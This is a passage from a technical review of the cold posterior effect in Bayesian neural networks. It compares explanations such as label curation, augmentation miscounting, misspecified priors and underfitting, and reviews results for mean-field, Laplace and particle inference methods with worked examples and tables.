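Aitchison tested the idea on two datasets from Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One was a random sample, and the other contained the galaxies on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling improved the test error and the negative log-likelihood by a factor of about 3 on the galaxies with high agreement, but by only about 20% on the random sample. Both runs used randomly rotated images, so augmentation may explain why cooling helped at all on the random sample, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two datasets.

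A second experiment used CIFAR-10H, which adds about 50 human labels to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Aitchison trained on these images and tested on the original training set. Cooling helped a great deal with the single original label per image, but far less with all 50 labels. However, using 50 labels makes the log-likelihood about 50 times larger, which is nearly the same as setting T to 1/50. Any explanation in which the data should get more weight, including a bad prior, would therefore predict this result. Aitchison accepts the similarity and argues that the extra weight is justified, since a Bayesian should use all the labels that exist.

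In the third experiment, Aitchison replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. The cold posterior effect shrank, disappeared and finally reversed. Aitchison argues that this would not have happened if a bad prior over the weights had caused the effect. The experiment is better evidence that clean labels matter, because the network and the prior stayed the same. It is less decisive about the prior, because a cold posterior follows the training labels more closely, so wrong labels should hurt it more regardless of why it helped with the original labels.

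Aitchison also found a strong effect for a point estimate, the peak of the tempered posterior, in a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation. A point estimate has no spread, so neither a variational family nor sampler noise can have caused this effect. Lowering the temperature only weakens the weight decay. But the peak at T = 1 is not guaranteed to be the best predictor, so this result is less puzzling than the effect for a full posterior.

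### Likelihoods that assume too much noise

Labels can have less noise than the likelihood assumes even when annotators didn't choose them by vote. Adlam, Snoek and Smith argued in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) that Bayesian networks overestimate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels and would remain with unlimited data. They demonstrated a cold posterior effect in Gaussian process regression with the exact posterior.

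In regression, tempering changes the assumed noise variance from v to Tv. If the true noise variance is 0.2 but the model assumes 1, tempering with T = 0.2 therefore gives the correct posterior. The model still adds too much noise to its predictions, because tempering corrects only the posterior.

A standard classifier has no setting like v. Its likelihood comes directly from the network's output probabilities, and many weight vectors that give the training labels a probability of only 0.8 or so remain plausible at T = 1. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* recommends that practitioners state their beliefs about label noise explicitly, either with a temperature or with a likelihood designed for the purpose, such as the noisy Dirichlet model that the paper proposes.

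If cold posteriors help because the model assumes too much noise, an optimiser that reaches a higher ELBO at T = 1 only approximates the wrong posterior more closely.

### Counting augmented images

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that a network's errors on several altered copies, or views, of the same image are correlated, while the usual likelihood treats training examples as independent. If any two views have errors with correlation ρ, then B views are worth

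B / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten views with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.22.

The right temperature depends on how the program counts the ten views of each image. If it treats them as separate examples, it overcounts the data and needs a temperature of 8.2. If it averages the log-likelihood over the views and counts the image once, as standard code does, it undercounts slightly and needs a temperature of 0.82. Hot and cold posteriors therefore both correct for miscounting the data. Bachmann and colleagues proved that tempering recovers the correct posterior exactly when estimating the mean of a Gaussian from noisy copies of the data, but in general it only reduces the error.

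The formula also limits how much miscounting can explain. Any number of views counts as at most 1/ρ independent ones, so a best temperature below 0.1 would require a correlation ρ below 0.1. In the regression version of the theory, the correlation is that low only if the true function changes between views by much more than the label noise. Mirroring a picture of a cat doesn't change what it shows, so the true function should hardly change, and miscounting alone seems too weak to explain the strongest effects.

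Experiments nevertheless supported the theory's prediction that a network should need less cooling when its output changes less between views, because its errors are then more correlated. Bachmann and colleagues built networks from group convolutions, layers designed to treat flipped and rotated images alike. When they added rotations by multiples of 90 degrees to the augmentation, an ordinary ResNet-20 needed a markedly lower temperature, but the temperature needed by the version with group convolutions hardly changed. A network almost completely insensitive to the augmentations did about as well without cooling as at its best temperature. Adding random rotations of 10 degrees, to which it was sensitive, made cooling useful again. As the researchers acknowledge, building in the symmetry also improves the prior over functions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of how views are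 counted.

### A valid likelihood that keeps the effect

Standard augmentation doesn't give a valid likelihood, because averaging log-probabilities over an image's augmented views and exponentiating gives values that don't add up to 1 across the classes. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, fixed this by averaging the network's outputs over the views before taking the logarithm, so that each image contributes one valid probability for its label.

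They averaged either the predicted probabilities or the logits, the raw scores from which the network computes probabilities. The choice matters when the views disagree. If the logits for two classes are (10, −10) for one view and (−1, 1) for another, averaging the probabilities gives the first class a probability of 0.56, while averaging the logits gives it 0.9999. Averaging probabilities therefore pushes the network itself to treat all views alike much more than averaging logits does.

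The average can't be computed exactly for random crops because it requires every possible view. Nabarro and colleagues averaged over eight random views at a time, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. In a second version, they allowed only eight augmentations, fixed before training, so they could compute the likelihood exactly.

They sampled the posterior of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, cooling made little difference. With augmentation and a valid likelihood, cooling still helped in three of the four versions, and the best result came from averaging probabilities over random views at T = 0.001. The exception was averaging logits over the eight fixed augmentations, which showed no cold posterior effect but predicted clearly worse than the other three.

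So the invalid likelihood can't be the whole explanation. A valid likelihood still counts only one label per image and allows for more label noise than there is, so the cold posterior effect may persist for the reasons given by Aitchison and by Kapoor and colleagues. The prior may also be wrong. Nabarro and colleagues suggest that the *absence* of the effect without augmentation is the real artefact, because a model without augmentation is worse. Their argument weakens Izmailov and colleagues' conclusion that augmentation causes the effect, but it doesn't cast doubt on the measurements behind that conclusion.

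Bachmann and colleagues object that this approach treats the views as hidden causes of the original image, when people make the views from the image. They prefer to treat the views as data and model the correlation between their errors. Neither group has run an exact sampler with such a model on photographs, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Either way, if a variational method needs a lower temperature on augmented images, the augmentation may be the cause, so the result is weak evidence about the Gaussian.

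### The causes compared on one network

In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tried to produce the cold posterior effect from each cause separately. They used ResNet-20 networks, Gaussian priors with variance 1 and the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues, with six temperatures from 0.001 to 1.

| Data | Cold posterior effect |
|---|---|
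| Full SVHN or CIFAR-10, no augmentation | None |
| Training set artificially curated | None |
| Training and test sets artificially curated | Yes |
| SVHN or CIFAR-10 with augmentation | Yes |
| Random subsets of SVHN, no augmentation | Yes, stronger for smaller subsets |

To curate the data artificially, they trained a classifier on part of it, drew S labels for each remaining image from the classifier's predicted probabilities, and kept the images whose S labels all agreed. The result matches Aitchison's simulations, including the need to curate the test set too. But SVHN and CIFAR-10 are already curated, and neither showed a cold posterior effect in its original form. So curation can cause the effect, but apparently not on its own at the strength found in these datasets.

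Noci and colleagues tested random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images, with the same number of sampling steps for each, and found a stronger cold posterior effect in the smaller subsets. They took this as a sign that the prior causes the effect. The log-likelihood grows with the number of examples while the log-prior stays the same, so the prior has more influence in a smaller subset. Curation would not explain a change in the best temperature, because a random subset is as carefully curated as the full dataset.

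They found the same pattern for a small network on two overlapping clusters of points, where the best boundary is a straight line. The network's boundary looked simpler at T = 0.01 than at T = 1. A Gaussian prior may thus give too much weight to complicated functions, although it is usually meant to favour simple ones.

This evidence against the prior is indirect. With less data, the posterior is wider as well as closer to the prior, so predictions average over more poor settings of the weights. Cooling would reduce that problem even if no better prior were available, so a direct test has to change the prior.

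### Heavy-tailed and correlated priors

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) examined the weights of networks trained with SGD to see which priors would suit them. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning that more of them were much larger than typical. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights in a filter were correlated.

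Heavy-tailed priors, such as the Laplace and Student-t distributions, improved the accuracy of fully connected networks and removed or even reversed the cold posterior effect. This is the clearest support for the view that the prior causes the effect. In a ResNet on CIFAR-10, however, heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect but predicted worse than correlated Gaussian priors. The correlated priors predicted better than the standard prior but did not remove the effect, and Nabarro and colleagues report that it even grew.

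A prior can remove the cold posterior effect by improving predictions at T = 1 or by worsening them at lower temperatures, but only the first fixes the model. The comparison between temperatures is also less clear for a Student-t prior, because cooling lightens its tails.

The effects of the prior and temperature also depend on the score used. With Gaussian priors, calibration was better at lower temperatures on FashionMNIST but at higher temperatures on MNIST, and detection of unfamiliar images was better at higher temperatures on both. Heavy-tailed priors made calibration worse on MNIST. A user who mainly wants good uncertainty estimates might therefore choose a different prior and temperature from one who wants accuracy.

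Theory also gives heavy-tailed priors some support. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) proves that, with these priors, the posterior converges to the true function at the best possible rate even when the likelihood is raised to a power below 1. That corresponds to a temperature above 1, so in this setting the posterior doesn't need cooling to behave well with enough data.

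### Priors on confident predictions

One can state a prior belief directly about the predictions instead of choosing a better distribution for the weights. Marek and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, built a prior that favours networks with high confidence on the training images, whatever class they predict. For T = 1/5, the prior multiplies the density by the fourth power of the highest predicted probability for each image, while the likelihood keeps its usual power of 1.

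If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the likelihood and the prior together contribute 0.9 × 0.9⁴ = 0.59, exactly what a cold likelihood would contribute. Marek and colleagues show that the two distributions have the same curvature at a peak where the network classifies every training image correctly, if the Gaussian part of the prior is rescaled to match. Near such a solution, a cold posterior is practically an ordinary posterior with a prior belief that labels are clear.

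A cold likelihood differs greatly from a confident prior with an ordinary likelihood when the network is confidently wrong. If the network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1, the cold likelihood contributes 0.00001, while the confident prior and ordinary likelihood together contribute 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 0.066. The confident prior therefore leads to a much smaller penalty for confident mistakes. Marek and colleagues found that the confident prior's posterior has many local peaks where training can get stuck, and that a cold likelihood doesn't have this problem.

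The two posteriors agree around the good solutions, but those solutions are much easier to reach under one of them. This matters to the dispute about optimisers because lowering the temperature can make training easier as well as change the model, and a gain from cooling may come from either effect.

### No cold posterior effect without underfitting

Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, connects these explanations through a property that they share. A wrong likelihood or prior produces a cold posterior effect only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits. The proof compares training and test loss as the likelihood gains weight. Write β for 1/T. For a tempered posterior,

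d/dβ E[ log p(D | w) ] = Var[ log p(D | w) ]

where the average and the variance are over draws of the weights. A variance can't be negative, so cooling always improves the average fit to the training data. If it also improves the test loss, then another distribution beats the ordinary posterior on both, which is how Zhang defines underfitting.

The argument depends largely on this definition, which counts any simultaneous improvement as underfitting, however small, and doesn't identify the cause. It also applies only to tempering the likelihood, whereas a cold posterior sharpens the prior too and may not fit the training data better.

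The effect of cooling depends on the direction of the error. In exact linear regression, assuming too much noise produced a cold posterior effect, while assuming too little made a temperature above 1 better. In a small convolutional network on MNIST, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.0005 held the weights so close to zero that the network underfitted badly and cooling helped a lot. Cooling helped much less with a standard deviation of 1, and the effect was also weaker in a larger network. Wenzel and colleagues had found a stronger effect in larger networks, which Zhang attributes to their use of cold instead of tempered posteriors.

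Zhang explains augmentation in the same way. When cooling is judged by the average test loss of single draws, its benefit equals the covariance between the draws' training and test losses. Useful augmentation makes the training loss a better predictor of the test loss, so the data should get more weight. Scrambling the pixels of the training images had the opposite effect and made cooling harmful by this measure.

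Zhang also proves that every tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior for some other model. Dividing the tempered likelihood by its total over all possible labels gives a valid likelihood with less label noise. That total becomes part of the prior, where it favours confident predictions on the training inputs. This answers the objection that tempering has no Bayesian interpretation, but the procedure still isn't fully consistent because the network predicts with the original likelihood, as Aitchison also notes.

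The first step of Zhang's argument also applies to variational inference. When the KL term has less weight, the best-scoring member of any variational family fits the training data at least as well as before. So if the mean-field Gaussian with the highest ELBO benefits from tempering, it is underfitting too. But the reason may be the family, since in linear regression such a Gaussian can be too wide even when the prior and likelihood are exactly right. We therefore can't tell from underfitting alone whether the family or the model is bad.

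### When the temperature stops mattering

With enough data, a conventional statistical model gives the same predictions at almost any temperature. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves this for posteriors that concentrate around a single best setting of the parameters, whether or not the model is correct. For example, if we estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 from n observations and a flat prior, the predictive variance at temperature T is 1 + T/n. With 100 observations, it is 1.01 at T = 1 and 1.001 at T = 0.1.

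In small samples, however, the temperature can matter. If a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, five tosses give no heads in about 1% of cases. A point estimate, which is the limit as T goes to zero, then predicts that heads will never come up, and any positive temperature does better. McLatchie and colleagues also found that choosing the temperature by cross-validation is unreliable, because the chosen value is often at one extreme or the other.

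They state that their assumptions are never met in Bayesian neural networks, where many different weight settings give the same function. The theorem still helps to interpret the experiments, because if predictions change a lot with temperature, the posterior has not concentrated as the theorem requires. This fits the stronger effect that Noci and colleagues found in small subsets. In a model that meets the conditions, the exact width of the posterior hardly affects predictions, so a simple variational family's errors in width would also matter little. The dispute over variational families is therefore mainly about models with many weights relative to their data.

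### Deep Q-learning without augmentation

The Q-learning agents in *Priors Matter*, by van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, start with little data and use a sampler without augmentation. The researchers tuned the settings for the game Breakout at T = 1, but lower temperatures gave higher scores, even in Breakout.

As in fully connected classifiers, the trained weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same width raised the scores at T = 1 without further tuning. A prior fitted to the weights of agents trained on other tasks raised them further, and almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in three of the games. The new priors made little difference at T = 0, so they narrowed the gap by improving the ordinary posterior rather than by worsening the point estimate, as a fix should.

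Changing the likelihood was less useful. The standard likelihood assumes that temporal-difference errors, the gaps between successive estimates of future reward, follow a Gaussian. Statistical tests rejected this assumption in all 19 environments. The researchers then fitted a separate likelihood to the errors of a trained agent in each game. T = 1 now beat T = 0, except in the game Asterix, where the agents learned nothing. But all the agents scored far below those with only the prior changed.

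The researchers attribute the poor scores at T = 0 to the very sharp peaks of the fitted likelihoods, which produce large and uneven gradients. A more realistic model can therefore do worse because it is harder to train. In that case, the cold posterior effect disappears more because of optimisation difficulties than because of a better posterior.

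## Seven inference methods compared at many temperatures

Curated labels, miscounted augmentation and a poor prior should affect every inference method applied to the same data. If cooling helps some methods much more than others, the way they approximate the posterior must matter too. Cheng and colleagues tested this with seven inference methods and four families of prior (Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy), at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, which removes one known cause of the cold posterior effect.

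The two mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, made the worst predictions even at their best temperatures. At the lowest temperatures, a mean-field Gaussian is almost a single ordinary network, so poor predictions there are more likely to come from training than from the limits of the mean-field family. Poor optimisation could therefore still be the problem, although IVON's better optimiser seems to be evidence against it.

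### The Laplace approximation and four particle methods

Bayes by Backprop and IVON both fit a mean-field Gaussian during training. The Laplace approximation instead puts a Gaussian around the weights ŵ of an already trained network, using the curvature of the loss there. *Laplace Redux* (2021) found that it performed about as well as other approximations and usually took much less computation, because it can start from an existing network.

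Cheng and colleagues used the linearised version, which replaces the network by

f(x; ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

where J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. According to *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the version without this step underfits, probably because the usual estimate of curvature already treats the network as linear. Predicting with the original network is then inconsistent with the fitted Gaussian.

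The other four methods use no Gaussian. They train several networks at once, called particles, and push them apart so that they spread over the posterior. In Wasserstein gradient descent (WGD), particle i moves in the direction

∇ log p(wᵢ | D) + (2/h) Σⱼ kᵢⱼ (wᵢ − wⱼ) / Σⱼ kᵢⱼ

The first term pulls the particle towards a peak of the posterior. The second pushes it away from the other particles. Here kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²/h) is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones. Without the second term, the particles are an ensemble of separately trained networks. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, showed that with it the particles converge to the true posterior as their number goes to infinity.

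Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) also pushes particles apart, but each one follows a weighted average of all the particles' gradients. D'Angelo and Fortuin warn that this can move a particle in the wrong direction when the posterior has many peaks, because a gradient computed near one peak may be useless near another.

Pushing weights apart doesn't guarantee different predictions. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that every particle could settle on a different peak and still compute the same function. Averaging them would then be no better than using one network. They instead compare the particles' outputs on a batch of inputs, push those outputs apart, and backpropagate the result to update the weights. Cheng and colleagues tested SVGD and WGD both in weight space and in this function-space form.

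### What changed with the prior, the method and the temperature

The choice of prior family had little effect. For each method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped across temperatures. The priors differed somewhat on the other scores, most clearly for WGD on FashionMNIST, but much less than the inference methods did.

*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* used a sampler and found that heavy-tailed priors helped fully connected networks. Cheng and colleagues note that its supplementary tests with mean-field inference also showed little sensitivity to the prior. This makes sense if the mean-field approximation stays close to trained networks, where the prior acts mainly as weight decay. A sampler that explores the whole posterior depends much more on how much probability the prior gives to large weights. Cheng and colleagues also kept each prior's settings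 fixed, so their result applies to the choice of prior family, not to the prior's width.

The inference methods differed far more.

| Methods | Effect of cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | Strong improvement | Weakest on all three datasets, even at the best temperatures |
| Linearised Laplace | Varies with dataset and score | Accuracy slightly above the mean-field methods, good negative log-likelihood, poor calibration |
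| SVGD and WGD, weight space | Little change | Often as good as one SGD network or better |
| SVGD and WGD, function space | Slight change | Often as good as one SGD network or better |

Cheng and colleagues describe the Laplace approximation somewhat inconsistently. In their results section they group it with the mean-field methods as having a pronounced cold posterior effect, but in their abstract and conclusion they call its behaviour varied or mixed.

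Its good negative log-likelihood and poor calibration are compatible. Suppose a two-class model is right 95% of the time but always 85% confident. Its calibration error is 0.10 and its negative log-likelihood is 0.249. A model with the same accuracy that is always 99.5% confident has a calibration error of only 0.045 but a worse negative log-likelihood, 0.270, because the loss on each mistake is so large.

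### Why weight-space particles hardly respond to temperature

Predictions from particles in weight space may stay the same across temperatures simply because the particles are far too close to the peaks at every temperature. Stable predictions therefore don't necessarily show that the posterior at T = 1 is already good.

Suppose the posterior is a round Gaussian with variance 1 in each direction, and ten particles are spread evenly around its peak at distance r. The posterior pulls each particle toward the peak with strength r. With the usual choice of h, the other nine push it away with strength about 1.09/r. The two balance at r = 1.04, whatever the number of weights. A draw from this posterior would lie about √D from the peak, where D is the number of weights. For a network of 11.2 million weights, that is 3,350. The particles are therefore about as concentrated as draws at a temperature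 of one ten-millionth, the lowest that Cheng and colleagues tried.

The conclusion probably carries over to real posteriors, even though they are not round, because the mismatch is so large. Wang and colleagues cite two earlier analyses in which SVGD's particles can collapse to a point estimate as the number of weights grows. Particles that start near different peaks also end up far apart, where the push between them is weak. Lowering the temperature weakens the push further relative to the pull, so at a temperature of one ten-millionth WGD is practically an ordinary ensemble. If WGD predicts about as well at T = 1 as it does at that temperature, it is probably close to an ordinary ensemble at T = 1 too.

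In function space, the push acts on at most a few thousand outputs rather than millions of weights, so it is outweighed by less. This would explain why temperature had slightly more effect there. Cheng and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which function-space repulsion spreads the predictions around each peak and cooling then changes how tightly they concentrate.

D'Angelo and Fortuin's own comparison also suggests that repulsion adds little to an ensemble's accuracy. The AUC in the table measures how well the networks' uncertainty separated FashionMNIST from MNIST, and CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

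| Method | FashionMNIST accuracy | AUC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 91.1% | 95.8% | 85.6% | 84.3% |
| SVGD | 91.1% | 96.0% | 85.1% | 82.5% |
| WGD | 91.2% | 96.0% | 85.9% | 83.8% |
| SVGD, function space | 89.9% | 95.6% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| WGD, function space | 91.3% | 97.1% | 84.9% | 79.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the function-space versions were less accurate than ordinary ensembles and worse at recognising unfamiliar images by this measure, although D'Angelo and Fortuin state that all their methods improve on ordinary ensembles in accuracy. Function-space repulsion helped most on a small regression problem with two clusters of data, where it closely matched HMC. Ordinary ensembles and weight-space particles were too confident between the clusters, so independent Gaussian weights are not the only cause of this kind of overconfidence.

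### Bayes by Backprop against IVON

Cheng and colleagues compared these two methods with the same variational family, data, priors and temperatures. This is nearly a fair test of the optimiser, and IVON did not clearly do better. But all four of their measures score predictions and none is the ELBO, so the comparison can't show which method came closer to the posterior.

The result also conflicts with that of Shen and colleagues, whose networks were more accurate when trained with IVON than with Bayes by Backprop or SGD. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 reached 94.3% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 0.175 with IVON, compared with 94.0% and 0.282 with SGD. They had tuned the settings on a smaller network and reused them unchanged.

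Tuning could explain much of the disagreement. For each combination of dataset, prior and temperature, Cheng and colleagues tried 18 settings for Bayes by Backprop, 12 for IVON and 8 for the Laplace approximation. The grids covered only the learning rate, how often to halve it, and the batch size. They left out h₀, the initial curvature, which strongly affects IVON's results. IVON's learning rate was either 0.1 or 0.01, while Shen and colleagues used 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

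A poor choice of h₀ can look like a cold posterior effect. Lowering the temperature narrows IVON's initial Gaussian, just as raising h₀ does. A network with h₀ = 0.01 at T = 1/50 therefore starts with almost the same spread as one with h₀ = 0.5 at T = 1. At T = 1, Shen and colleagues got accuracy six percentage points higher with the larger h₀. If Cheng and colleagues' h₀ was too small, cooling may have helped partly by narrowing the initial Gaussian.

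Batch normalisation is another possible cause. Shen and colleagues report that IVON "does not go well with" it, and they used filter response normalisation for their ImageNet network. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether their ResNet-18 had batch normalisation, which is part of the standard design. At test time, batch normalisation uses averages collected during training. With IVON or Bayes by Backprop, those averages are taken over many random draws of the weights and may not suit any particular draw. The Laplace and particle methods don't perturb the weights during training, so batch normalisation could harm only the two mean-field methods.

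### What the coldest runs imply about the family

At a temperature of one ten-millionth, the best mean-field Gaussian is practically a point estimate, so training it well should give about the same accuracy as SGD.

The mean-field methods seem to have fallen short of the SGD network, since they were consistently weaker than the particle methods, which often only matched it. The excess variance that Odgers and colleagues describe can't easily explain a deficit that remains after so much cooling. Poor settings or an unsuitable architecture are more likely reasons.

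Extreme cooling may itself harm IVON's optimisation. When σ is small, each curvature estimate equals the gradient times a random number, divided by σ. At the same h, cooling from T = 1 to T = 10⁻⁷ makes σ about 3,200 times smaller, so the noise in each estimate becomes about 3,200 times larger. These estimates also set the step sizes, so IVON doesn't simply turn into SGD at low temperatures.

### Gaussians against particles

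The comparison between Gaussian and particle methods is meant to vary the form of the approximation, but it also varies the number of networks. Each particle is a separately trained network, while the Gaussian methods start from one training run. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many particles they used, and their only non-Bayesian baseline is a single SGD network.

Averaging several solutions can produce a large gain by itself, as it did for both SGD and IVON in Shen and colleagues' tests. A fairer test would compare the particles with an ordinary ensemble and with a mixture of several mean-field Gaussians. Until someone runs that test, the particles' lead is good evidence that averaging several solutions helps, but only weak evidence against Gaussians.

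Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their limited tuning may not show each method at its best. They also chose settings by validation accuracy, which can select a network with poorly calibrated probabilities, and they attribute a spike in the Laplace approximation's negative log-likelihood and calibration error to this. They used only three random seeds, so small differences between priors or between particle methods are uncertain. The low ranking of the mean-field methods in these runs is more certain because it appeared on all three datasets. Tuning each temperature separately was a strength of the design, since settings chosen at one temperature could have put the others at a disadvantage.

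They advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature, and consider the family of prior last. They recommend starting with WGD, in either form, at a low temperature.

### A more favourable result for mean-field inference

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*, viewed mean-field Gaussians more favourably. They compared these Gaussians with HMC on 500 noisy points from a wave, using networks with either one hidden layer of up to 2,000 units or up to six layers of 20 units. They didn't vary the temperature.

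With one hidden layer, HMC predicted more accurately than mean-field inference at every width, with both ReLU and sigmoid activations. With ReLU, the mean-field network generally improved as depth increased, while the HMC network got worse. HMC's 95% intervals also covered the true curve too rarely, with coverage sometimes close to zero outside the range of the training data. Mean-field intervals usually had better coverage, so Sheinkman and Wade concluded that mean-field inference gave the better uncertainty estimates overall.

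They suggest that HMC may have explored the posterior poorly, which would make it an unreliable reference here. Wider intervals also don't necessarily mean a better approximation, since a mean-field Gaussian can be too uncertain near the training data.

With 1,000 or 2,000 sigmoid units, the mean-field predictions returned to the prior, as expected from Coker and colleagues' theorem for very wide networks, but ReLU networks of the same width still fitted the data. A ranking of inference methods on one architecture may therefore not hold on another, which also limits how far Cheng and colleagues' results generalise.

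The two studies agree on two points. Sheinkman and Wade found no considerable and systematic difference between Gaussian and Student-t priors, and also got better results by combining several approximations. They trained a mean-field network with 20 units from ten random starting points, then either averaged the ten predictive distributions equally or chose their weights by estimated performance on left-out data. Both combinations improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates, including outside the range of the training data. One HMC run on this network took as long as 35 mean-field runs, so all ten mean-field runs took less than a third as long as one HMC run.
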